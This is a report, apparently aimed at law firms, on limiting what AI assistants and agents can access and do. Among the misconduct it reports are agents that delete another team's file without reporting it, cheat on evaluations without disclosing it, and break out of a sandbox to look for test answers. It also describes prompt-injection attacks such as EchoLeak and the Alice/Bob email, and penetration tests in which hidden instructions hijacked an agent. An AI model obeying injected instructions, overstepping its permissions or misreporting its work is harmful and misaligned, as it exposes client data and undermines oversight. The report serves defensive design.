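Many products limit an AI assistant only by the user's own permissions. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, retrieves only company data that the user already has permission to view, according to *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026). There is a reasonable case for relying on this limit alone, since a firm that trusts an associate with 40,000 documents is letting the assistant read them on her behalf. But a lawyer who can open two clients' files generally may not use one client's secrets for the other, and an assistant that draws on both in a single answer makes it easy to do so by accident.

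Valente and Zalewski (2026), in *Beyond Zero*, a paper on Google's security plans, warn that attackers can exploit an agent that inherits all of its user's permissions, which are often already too broad. They propose deciding whether to allow each action on each document separately, based on facts about the user, the agent, the data and the user's current assignment. In one example, an assignment requires data only on customers A, B and C, which makes it similar to a client matter. The paper describes a design and reports no measurements.

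Applying only R is worse because an agent that logs in with its own account can become a confused deputy even without an outside attacker. Users can ask it for files that they cannot open themselves.

Databases need finer checks than documents do. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) distinguishes three: whether the user may see the person or company in the question, whether the user may use that data source, and which fields the system must hide. Software outside the model should make these checks before the query runs and before the assistant asks a clarifying question. If a partner asks a billing assistant about "Falcon" and it offers a list of every project with that name, the list could reveal an unannounced deal.

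The four sets also leave out the people who will read the answer. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue that everyone involved in an exchange must have permission to see the content. They describe an attack in which Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. Hidden text in his email instructs her assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose the date that matches the number. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds that revenue is $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends the reply, which reveals the revenue to Bob.

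Under their rule, the assistant could use only material that both Alice and Bob may open, unless Alice explicitly consented to more. Without that exception, an assistant would be nearly useless for writing to opponents, because a lawyer drafting a settlement offer relies on instructions that the other side must never see. But a busy lawyer may click "allow" on every letter and be no better protected than Alice. It would be safer for the lawyer to type the terms of the offer herself and let the assistant draft the rest from documents the two sides have already exchanged.

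### Filtering before and after the search

If a user may see only three of the ten passages nearest to a question, software that searches first and filters afterwards returns just those three. Software that filters first returns up to ten passages, adding the next nearest ones the user may see. The added passages are less relevant but may still contain the answer.

Arceo and Narsing, who work at the software company Red Hat, tested whether permission checks stop an AI system from retrieving documents the user is not allowed to see. They created three imaginary departments with 100 documents each and asked 300 questions designed to fetch another department's material. Without permission checks, 98% to 100% of these questions returned at least one forbidden passage, and with checks, none did. They also tried 90 prompt injections, which retrieved forbidden material in 62% to 80% of cases without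 the checks and in none with them. The injections failed because ordinary software, rather than the model, enforced the permissions. The checks added about 19 milliseconds to an answer that took several seconds.

In a separate test, Arceo and Narsing used a database that could filter only after searching. No forbidden passages got through, but the share of correct passages that reached the top five fell from 100% in an index of 100 passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000, even though the software fetched five times as many passages as it needed. The researchers were testing their own design on synthetic documents with correct ownership records. The lack of leaks shows that the mechanism works when the permissions are right, and a firm with messy permissions should not expect the same result.

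Filtering after the search also gives programmers more chances to make mistakes. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated bugs in a filter that ran in application code, and 2 of 1,000 queries leaked data. None leaked when the database filtered as part of the search. The leak rate depends on which bugs they simulated, so it is weak evidence of how often real firms would leak data. Their sample query also relies on a programmer to include the permission condition. A firm can remove that risk by having the database add the condition to every query automatically.

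*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies on protecting retrieval systems, cites an experiment that seems to contradict Arceo and Narsing's result. Systems that filtered after the search exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of queries. The results probably differ because the experiment counted passages fetched before the filter ran, while Arceo and Narsing counted passages that came out at the end. The earlier stage also matters, because fetched passages may be logged or sent to a re-ranking model run by another supplier.

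Filtering first can make a search miss relevant passages. Large indexes save time by finding approximate matches, moving from one passage to similar ones, and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) notes that filters break the assumptions behind this method. If most passages along the way are off limits, the search can stop before it reaches good permitted ones. Limiting the search to one matter largely avoids the problem. A matter with 800 documents of 20 passages each has 16,000 passages, few enough for a computer to compare the question with every one.

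### Why the model should not decide

A simpler design gives the model wide access and tells it to withhold whatever the user should not see. Several benchmarks from 2026 suggest this is unsafe. *SudoBench* (2026) tested models on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. Without information about authorisation, the models refused only 40% of the unauthorised requests, unsurprisingly, since the two requests in a pair looked identical. With that information, they still failed many authorised requests. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 completed 60% of these, up from 32% without it.

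*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) helps to explain the failures. Agents often read restricted records before checking whether they were allowed to. When given a checklist of what to verify, they looked up the deciding facts themselves and got between 97.2% and 100% of the restricted tasks right. They could apply the rule, but did not recognise on their own that a particular read needed authorisation. A firm should probably supply such a checklist, but if ethical walls failed in even 1% of requests, a large firm would have breaches every day.

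An AI assistant can appear to withhold confidential information when its search has merely failed to find it. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether personal assistants with a memory would keep their owner's protected facts from other people. When the assistants protected a fact, it was because they did not have it, not because they had applied a permission. In one system that could be examined more closely, the conversation containing the secret fell outside the top ten search results for 76.7% of the questions. A firm that improved the search in such an assistant could therefore make it leak more.

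### Old permission errors

Even a perfect filter depends on accurate permissions, and in many organisations staff can open far more data than intended. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls that when Microsoft announced Copilot in 2023, permissions at its customers were "an unmanaged jungle" and security relied on obscurity. Access management tools have improved since, but old permissions remain until someone changes them.

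An AI assistant can expose a confidential file without bypassing any permissions. For example, a manager might save a redundancy list on a site that a colleague opened to the whole firm years earlier. Nobody finds it, because they would need to know which site and folder to look in. Then an employee asks the new assistant to help plan her team's work for next year, and its search finds the list in a second. She already had permission to open the file, and the effort of finding it was its only protection.

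Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, a security start-up that sells tools for monitoring agents, told John that permission systems rested on the assumption that "adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans". He said Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it, but he gave no figures. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it would expose confidential data. The survey came from CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, and it measured concern about leaks more than actual leaks.

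To clean up access permissions, a firm lists the sites and folders that everyone or a large group can open, and starts with the most sensitive. The owner of each confirms who still needs access. The IT department then removes everyone else's access, along with old sharing links and abandoned sites. Many law firms have long let all their lawyers open any matter that isn't behind an ethical wall, so that they can find precedents. Their partners have the harder task of deciding whether this still makes sense once an AI assistant can read everything at once.

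Correcting file permissions can take months. In the meantime, a firm can use Restricted Content Discovery, a Microsoft feature that hides chosen sites from Copilot. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) recommends it for sites with confidential material. The feature does not correct the underlying permissions, so anyone with the link to a file can still open it. A firm can also log in as an ordinary trainee and ask the assistant about salaries, redundancies and settlements. This test takes an afternoon and would probably find some of the worst permission errors.

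### Sensitivity labels and the Copilot fault of early 2026

A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" that staff or software attach to a file or email. Labels can help enforce a client's restrictions, but they do not necessarily block anything. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises firms to check what rights the label grants and whether a data loss prevention rule makes Copilot exclude files that carry it. Even with a working rule, titles and citations can appear, and a title alone may be enough to reveal a secret takeover.

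Unlabelled files are a further gap. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (December 2026) describes a planned control that would keep unlabelled files and emails out of answers from Cowork, another Microsoft AI tool, if Microsoft's software had already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027. When Liu and colleagues tested a system that treated unlabelled documents as open, with 12.5% of the labels missing, the model again copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. Treating unlabelled documents as closed is safer, but the assistant then can't use even the useful ones until someone labels them.

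Labels and rules can also fail because of faults in the supplier's software. Customers first reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, despite rules meant to exclude them. In an advisory dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* reported that the repair was still incomplete in mid-February and that Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations were affected.

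According to digit.fyi, inboxes were not affected, but Copilot may have reached whole threads in the two folders, including incoming messages. A notice about the fault also appeared on a support site for health service staff in England. The health service told the BBC that no patient information had been exposed, TahawulTech reported.

In a statement quoted by Briefly, Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see". This is plausible, because the emails were in the user's own folders. Under the access rule, the fault left U intact but broke C, and a law firm needs both. A client who has forbidden AI on its matter would not be reassured that only its own lawyer saw the summary, since Copilot should not have processed the email at all. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which can be true only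 in the sense that customers' settings had not changed.

A firm can test whether Copilot withholds the contents of labelled emails, even though it cannot inspect Microsoft's code. It could put a labelled email about an invented project in every mail folder of a test account and ask Copilot about the project each week. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros ran a similar test after the fix, using an email about a "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents because of the label. Such a reply protects the contents but confirms that the project exists. It did no harm in this test because the tester had written the email, but the same reply about a colleague's file could reveal a deal.

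### Ethical walls in AI tools

A label such as "Highly Confidential" is not specific enough to act as an ethical wall, because two competing clients' files may both carry it and it does not identify which lawyers may open which files. Law firms keep that information in conflict-checking software and in the access controls of their document systems. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, points out that if a wall fails, a court can disqualify the entire firm from a matter.

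An AI tool can bypass an ethical wall even when the document system still enforces it. Intapp, whose conflict-checking software many large American firms use, gives the example of a lawyer who copies a matter's documents into a shared AI workspace and invites a colleague on the wrong side of the wall. The colleague still cannot open the originals, but he can read the copies. Harvey (2026) announced in July that its product would enforce Intapp's walls. Both companies have a product to sell, and their announcements give no failure rates. A firm that buys the integration should test it, for example by inviting a walled-off colleague to a workspace, or by moving a lawyer across a wall in the middle of a conversation and timing how long she keeps her access.

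To enforce an ethical wall in its own search index, a firm tags every passage with its matter number, and the search software checks the conflict system's current list of excluded people on every query. For the most sensitive matters, a separate index is safer than a filter on a shared one, because a faulty filter could expose restricted passages in the shared index. Each extra index costs money and needs maintenance, so few firms will want one for every matter.

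### Copies outside the document system

AI tools also produce new material from client documents, and this material does not automatically keep their permissions. If an associate asks for a summary of a restricted file and saves it in a general folder, the index picks up the summary and the assistant can show it to anyone. Microsoft has partly dealt with this. According to Kusenberg's *Copilot Created the Document* (2026), files that Copilot creates have inherited the highest label among their sources since 1 July 2026. However, Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026) reported in October that audio summaries stay unlabelled if the user leaves them in a Copilot notebook.

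Some assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next. Suppose an associate moves from a team defending a company to a team suing it. The firm can remove her access to the old files that day, but the assistant may still have notes from her earlier work. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* proposes recording who was present when the assistant stored each fact, and using the fact later only if everyone now present belonged to that group. The assistant would not use a fact stored in a conversation with Alice alone when talking to Bob. A law firm would also have to record the matter, because the same people may work together for different clients.

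Caches save money by storing answers for reuse. If two people ask similar questions, the second may receive the first person's answer without a new search, and so without a new permission check. A firm can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each matter and emptying it whenever permissions change.

The index is itself a copy of the client's documents, and attackers can sometimes turn embeddings back into approximate text. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that deleted passages can remain recoverable until someone rebuilds the index. The severity of the risk depends on the attacker's tools, and those tested on clinical notes recovered almost nothing, even when the researchers left the notes unprotected. But a firm that has promised to delete a client's files should also rebuild the index, and check that its supplier does the same with any index it holds.

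Scanning the answers can still miss client data that gets past these controls. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source. Longer word-for-word copying fell to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the last reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. The figure was only 3.3% after a single question, so a firm that tests its filter with one question at a time will badly overestimate the protection it provides.

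Training a model further on the firm's documents creates the copy that is hardest to control, because the firm can't block a particular user's access to particular documents within the model. Bhatt and colleagues would restrict such a model to people who are allowed to open every document it was trained on. Under that rule, a firm-wide model could be trained only on documents that everyone at the firm may open, and a model trained on one matter's files could be used only by that matter's team.

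### The cost to shared knowledge

The same trade-off applies to retrieval. In the worked example, the assistant cannot use 39,200 of the documents the associate can open, which may include the firm's best precedents. A tax adviser who asks what the firm has told other clients about a tax relief gets no answer, although clients hire large firms partly for that experience. None of the studies above measured how much useful work a firm loses when it limits its assistant to one matter.

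Tight limits can also harm the client they are meant to protect. If the assistant can search only 800 documents and finds no earlier advice on a point, a lawyer may conclude that the firm has never given any, and repeat work or contradict a colleague. The assistant should show which collections it searched, without revealing anything about what lies outside them.

A firm can offset some of what it loses by restricting access to client data if its lawyers build a library of precedents, stripped of client details and open to everyone. Removing those details takes expensive lawyer time and makes documents harder to find. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which removing names and similar details reduced the number of relevant results by up to 35%. Some documents cannot be disguised because anyone in the industry would recognise the deal.

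A firm can also let a lawyer request wider access when she needs it. Valente and Zalewski describe systems that ask users to justify a request or get a manager's approval. In a law firm, the partner in charge of the other matter could approve access to one old memorandum for one day, if that client's terms allow it. If such requests become routine, partners will approve them unread, so the library has to be good enough that lawyers rarely need to ask. For an unannounced takeover, the firm should keep the assistant inside the matter, even though it then can't use material from other matters.

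## Limiting what an AI agent may do without approval

Access limits cap how much client data an AI agent can expose, but an agent that can open only the 800 documents of one matter can still email all 800 to the other side. A firm also has to limit what the agent does with the documents it can open, because outsiders wrote some of them and may have intended to manipulate the agent.

### How prompt injection works

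A language model takes in the firm's standing instructions, the lawyer's request and an opponent's letter as one stretch of text and predicts what should follow. The firm's software can mark where the letter starts and ends, but nothing inside the model guarantees that it won't follow instructions in the letter.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter who asks a model whether candidates' CVs meet the requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may do so. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which published the article in December 2025.

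Prompt injection resembles the SQL injection that let CodeWall's agent into McKinsey's database, because in both cases an outsider supplies data and the system treats it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping data and commands separate, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text, so it has no such separation. David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and warns that people who know SQL injection well often assume it has one. The article advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

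Filters and special training stop many attacks, but not all. Gray Swan's *Latest News* says that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models in a contest reported in March 2026, and some attacks succeeded against every model. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, concludes that whoever runs an agent must assume it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches the model.

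### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes this as the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in an AI product already in use.

The email read like an ordinary business message to a colleague, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot's search fetched the email along with internal documents. The email's instructions made the model put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically contacted that address, as it would to load a picture, and so sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

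Microsoft had prepared for parts of this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and the software blocked sites that Microsoft had not approved. The researchers got round both measures, the second by relaying the request through an approved Microsoft service. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database listed it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

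Copilot could not send email on its own in this attack, but loading a picture was enough to communicate with outsiders. A firm that checked a list of Copilot's tools might have missed this route. A related attack in 2025, ShadowLeak, used a hidden instruction in an email to make ChatGPT's research agent search a Gmail inbox and visit an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a firm watching its own network could have missed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August.

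Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping outsiders' emails out of the input that holds internal documents. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but a law firm would find it hard to follow, because a lawyer answering an opponent's letter needs the letter and the client's file together.

### The Rule of Two

EchoLeak depended on text from an outsider that carried an instruction to the model, access to confidential data and a way to send that data out of the firm. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails.

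Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of the following in any one session: untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check should approve its actions.

The agent that collects signed confidentiality agreements from four bidders has all three. It reads the bidders' emails, works in the deal's files and sends reminders. The firm could remove any one of these:

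| What the firm removes | How | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | The agent reads email only from trusted senders | The bidders are the people whose email it has to read |
| Confidential data | The agent works in a separate mailbox that holds only the agreements | The mailbox still reveals who is bidding |
| Outward action | The agent drafts the reminders and a person sends them | Somebody has to read each one |

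Most client work will probably fall in the last row, since lawyers, auditors and consultants read other people's documents alongside their client's. An agent's capabilities can also change during a session. Meta describes an agent that searches the internet first, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Software can enforce the same order by tracking what the agent has read. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a system that can refuse an otherwise permitted external message because the agent opened a confidential file earlier in the session. Tallam works for a vendor and has tested the decision software, but not yet with a live agent.

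The rule covers the worst results of prompt injection and little else. Meta says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive access. The website chatbot in Oregon's ethics opinion could easily satisfy the rule, because it needs no confidential data to read a stranger's messages and send an engagement letter, but the firm could still acquire a client by accident.

David C reports a stricter rule from a discussion between two software developers, under which a model that processes someone's text has only that person's privileges. An agent that had just read an opponent's letter could then do nothing in the firm's systems, because the opponent has no privileges there. This is very safe, but the agent couldn't compare the letter with the client's file in the same step.

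### Design patterns and what they cost

To get round this problem, researchers have split agents so that the part that reads an outsider's text does not choose the actions. One of two 2025 papers that David C points to, by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, sets out several patterns for doing this. Under one pattern, the agent fixes its list of steps before it opens any outside document. The bidders' agent would plan to look for each of the four agreements, file those it finds and send a standard reminder to the addresses already on the matter's record. A hidden instruction in a bidder's email could make it misfile an attachment, but could not add a recipient. Under another pattern, a model without tools reads the email and returns only a fixed type of answer, such as whether the attachment is signed.

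In the other paper, Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, describe a system called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks each action against a policy before taking it. A law firm's policy might allow a document from a client's file to be sent only to addresses on that matter's record.

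This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. These tests used 2025 models and did not include legal tasks. The drop could well be larger in a law firm, because legal work often depends on the contents of documents from outsiders. If a client emails, "Please make the changes in the attached list," the agent cannot plan the changes before it reads the list. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

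### The confused deputy in a procurement system

The confused deputy problem, which predates language models, arises when a program checks its own authority to act but not the requester's.

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describes a procurement agent that becomes a "confused deputy", a trusted program whose permissions an attacker misuses, in this case to change contracts and approve payments. The organisation had taken ordinary shortcuts, giving the agent broad access to avoid delays and checking its permissions only when first installing it. Other agents had also come to rely on its output. The attack triggers no alert because the agent has permission for everything it does.

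The finance system in this scenario confirms that the agent may approve payments, but it also needs to check who requested the payment and whether that person may request it. In conventional software, a programmer can pass the requester's identity along with the request. A language model processes the requester's text together with everyone else's, so it cannot reliably identify whose text led to an action. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Software outside the model therefore has to treat any action the agent takes after reading an outsider's text as one the outsider may have requested.

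In a type of payment fraud familiar to law firms, criminals take over the email account of a seller's solicitor and send new bank details on the day a house sale completes. A careful cashier rings the solicitor on a number already on file, but an AI agent with access to the client account might pay without checking. The firm should therefore require the same phone call before any person or agent can change the details.

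### Limits around the agent

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers and compares agents along seven dimensions, including the sources they read, the data they access and the actions they take. More flexibility in any dimension generally gives attackers more opportunities, so a firm should first ask how much flexibility the task needs.

Each agent should have its own identity. If the bidders' agent logs in as the partner, the log will record the agent's actions as the partner's, and the firm can stop the agent only by locking the partner out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to give every agent its own cryptographic keys, keep a register of agents and refuse access to any not on it. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a request for access should also establish whom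 the agent is acting for and why. The document system can then apply the user's permissions as well as the agent's.

A tool allow list names the actions an agent can take, and software blocks the rest. The list is much more useful when each tool is narrow. With a general email tool, the bidders' agent can write anything to anyone, but a tool that only sends the standard reminder to a bidder on the matter's record leaves an attacker almost nothing to change. The agencies want organisations to approve specific versions of each tool and recheck them regularly, since an update can add new abilities.

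Permissions should end when the task does. OpenAI describes a system in which a user's request creates a token for that task, and the agent's software exchanges it for short-lived credentials that each cover a specific resource and action. The software keeps these credentials out of the model's input, so an injected instruction cannot make the model reveal them. The bidders' agent might have access to one mailbox until the fourth agreement arrives, after which a stolen credential would no longer work.

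If the agent runs code, it should do so in a sandbox, and the firm should block outbound traffic to all but a few destinations. The firm should also check what those destinations do because, as EchoLeak showed, an approved service that forwards requests can let traffic reach any address. A sandbox can also fail. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cyber security test. A firm should therefore keep client files and credentials out of any sandbox that doesn't need them.

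Spending limits stop an agent that is stuck in a loop, or that an attacker is using to run up the firm's bill. Dehghantanha calls the second case "Denial of Cash". A limit on the number of actions can protect clients too. The agent needs to send only a handful of emails a day to chase four bidders, so a cap of ten would prevent a mass mailing, but not a single email that gives away the bid price.

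The agencies recommend increasing an agent's autonomy in stages and reducing it after failures, but they do not say how much evidence a firm needs before each increase. As a rough guide, if an agent makes no errors in *n* similar tasks, the firm can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 50 reminders without an error, the true rate could still be 6%, and after 300 it could be 1%. This applies only to ordinary errors. Attackers choose their timing and wording, so even a long error-free record is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to an attack.

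### Penetration tests of two agent systems

In 2025, IBM researchers attacked two proprietary agent systems to test whether such limits worked. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) does not name the systems, which belonged to organisations with formal development and review processes.

One of the AI agents tested was an assistant that diagnoses and repairs bugs in software projects. It starts work when a project's owner tags a bug report. In a public project, almost anyone can write one of these reports. The testers hid instructions in a report so that the web page did not show them but the assistant still received them. When a report contradicted the project's actual code, the assistant often treated the report as correct. It could run only commands on an approved list, but some of those commands could start others, and the testers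 used them to take control of the machine. From there they could reach stored copies of other projects.

The development team believed that an owner who applied the tag was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the owner had approved the task before the agent chose its actions, and could not see the text that would determine them. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that user approval "is not a reliable security boundary".

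The other system let customers build their own agents. When the testers asked for code that would connect the machine to an outside server, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. Nothing blocked the outbound connection. The testers also found that data stayed in storage after a session ended, so one user might have been able to read another user's data. In a law firm, that could expose one client's documents to a team acting for another client.

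Two tests are too few to show how common these faults are, and the developers may have fixed them since. Both systems also ran code, which many agents in professional firms do not need to do. But the faults, such as weak isolation and open outbound connections, were ordinary, and experienced developers had missed them.

Adding more rules doesn't necessarily help. Eykholt and colleagues also examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, as it stood in February 2026. It had permission lists for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, with complicated rules about which list took priority. They warn that users can easily misconfigure these lists, and that an audit may not reveal the mistakes because each setting is valid, even if it isn't what the user meant. A firm with five narrow agents, each with a short permission list, will find mistakes more easily than a firm with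 one agent and a long list of exceptions.

### Which actions need approval

The agencies want organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. OpenAI suggests identifying the "maximum completed effect", meaning the most serious result an agent can produce before someone else has to make a decision. The table applies these ideas to common tasks in law and consulting. The ratings are judgements, and they would need to be stricter for a sealed case or a secret takeover.

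| Action | Impact of an error | Can the firm reverse it? | Suggested approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter or a slide inside the matter | Low until someone uses it | Yes | None, but a professional checks it before use |
| Rename or move files within the matter | Moderate | Yes, if the system keeps old versions | None, with a daily list of changes |
| Send a fixed reminder to a known contact | Low to moderate | No | Each message at first, then perhaps a sample |
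| Send client data, advice or a pricing model outside the firm | High | No | A person on the matter reviews each message |
| Delete records or change who can open a file | High | Sometimes | The partner in charge |
| Pay money, sign or accept terms | High | Rarely | Someone with authority to bind the firm or client |
| File a document or write to a court | High | A correction leaves the original on record | A lawyer decides and files |

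For Californian lawyers, the state bar's guidance already settles the last row by prohibiting autonomous court filing. It also requires safeguards and human review before client information leaves the firm. The fixed reminder is harder to judge because it tells bidders only what they already know, but the fact that the sale is happening is client information. A lawyer could argue that approving the wording and recipients in advance counts as human review. Until the state bar confirms this, a cautious Californian firm would have someone check each reminder before it is sent.

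The same tool can fall into several rows, so a firm cannot classify actions by tool alone. An agent might send an email to chase a signature or to disclose a settlement figure. Software can distinguish many of these cases by checking the recipient, the attachments and the matter. It should also treat sharing a link as sending, because an agent that gives outsiders access to a folder discloses its contents even if it messages no one.

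An agent can also exceed its task while staying within its permissions. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoicing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. Similarly, if one bidder returned the confidentiality agreement with a clause struck out, the bidders' agent might accept the amended version to get all four signatures, and the client would lose a protection without knowing it.

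An agent's access to sensitive records needs limits even when a person must approve its outgoing messages. OpenAI points out that blocking a message does not undo the agent's earlier reading of those records, and the data may still leave by another permitted route.

### The time approval takes

Suppose a firm's agents take 400 actions a day. If a person spends one minute approving each, the work takes 6 hours 40 minutes, most of a working day. If the firm sends only 5% of the actions for review, a person can spend three minutes on each of the 20 and finish in an hour.

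The safety of the shorter review depends on which 20 actions the person sees. Suppose a reviewer who skims all 400 catches half of the harmful ones, while a careful reviewer catches 90% of those among the 20. If the software picks the 20 at random, they will include about 5% of the harmful actions, and the reviewer will catch 4.5%. To do better than skimming, the software must send at least 56% of the harmful actions to the reviewer, because 90% of 56% is just over half. These catch rates are invented, but they illustrate why the choice of actions matters more than the extra two minutes. The firm should be able to reverse the 380 actions that skip review, and somebody should still look at a few of them each week to check that the software is choosing well.

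There is little direct evidence on how often people in professional firms approve an agent's requests without reading them. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways its own rule can fail, but gives no rate. In the phishing experiment at UC San Diego Health, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, which suggests that people hurry past screens that interrupt their work. Approving a letter to an opponent is more serious than skipping a lesson, though, so people may take more care over it.

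If a partner approves 99% of an AI agent's requests, the agent may be very good or the partner may have stopped reading them. To help tell which, the firm could record how long each approval takes and occasionally insert a request that the partner should refuse, such as a reminder addressed to the wrong bidder.

The approval screen should show the exact message, the full address of every recipient, the attachments and any outside documents the agent read. It should show the text of those documents as the model received it, since the testers at IBM hid their instructions from anyone who looked at the normal page. The software must then send exactly what the person approved. The approver should also know the matter, because a colleague from the IT department cannot tell whether a settlement figure is meant to go out today.

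Some firms will want a second AI model to approve routine requests. The agencies suggest requiring agreement among several agents for moderate risks and adding human approval for high ones. A second model avoids the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers, but if both models read the same letter, an instruction hidden in it may mislead both.

### Why the limits should not depend on the model

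Agents sometimes cause harm without any attacker. In December 2026 Gray Swan published results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. In a law firm, the deleted file could be evidence that a court has ordered the client to keep.

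OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. According to InternetUA, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The scenarios probably encourage cheating more than normal work does, so these rates are not forecasts. If they did hold in normal work, a firm that gave its agents 400 tasks a day would see about three cases of cheating a day with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 16 with Claude Fable 5.2.

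Instructions reduce cheating by AI agents but do not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on hacking exercises. With the strictest wording, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after some of the warnings. Others stopped looking up solutions on the web and began to probe the test system instead. Firms also cannot rely on agents to disclose their own cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it and that the models did not reliably disclose it.

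Choosing a better-behaved model is still worthwhile, and on these figures it could prevent most incidents. But a firm's software supplier often chooses the model and may replace it at any time. Two Gemini 4 models that Gray Swan lists within a week of each other in November 2026 cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. If the software that sends email blocks the release of a client's file until a lawyer approves it, that block applies whichever model is in use.

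## Monitoring AI behaviour and stopping an agent

An agent that needed approval for every action would save little time, so most of its actions go ahead without prior review. The firm monitors the agent to find out which of those actions were errors or thefts. Monitoring cannot undo a disclosure, but it can help the firm stop the agent sooner after its first harmful action.

### The record of one action

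Take the agent that collects signed confidentiality agreements from four bidders. One afternoon it sends a reminder meant for Bidder C to a contact at Bidder D. Both contacts are on the matter's record, so the email tool allows the message, and Bidder D learns the name of a rival. The firm's log should then contain an entry like this:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator learns from it |
|---|---|---|
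| User and agent | The partner, through the bidders' agent | Whom the agent was acting for |
| Matter | Sale of a logistics company | Which client to consider telling |
| Input | The partner's request and an email from Bidder D | Whether an outsider's text may have led to the action |
| Documents | Contact list, Bidder C's unsigned agreement | What the agent could have disclosed |
| Tool call | Send the standard reminder about Bidder C to a named person at Bidder D | What the agent tried to do |
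| Result | Delivered at 16:10 | Whether it succeeded |

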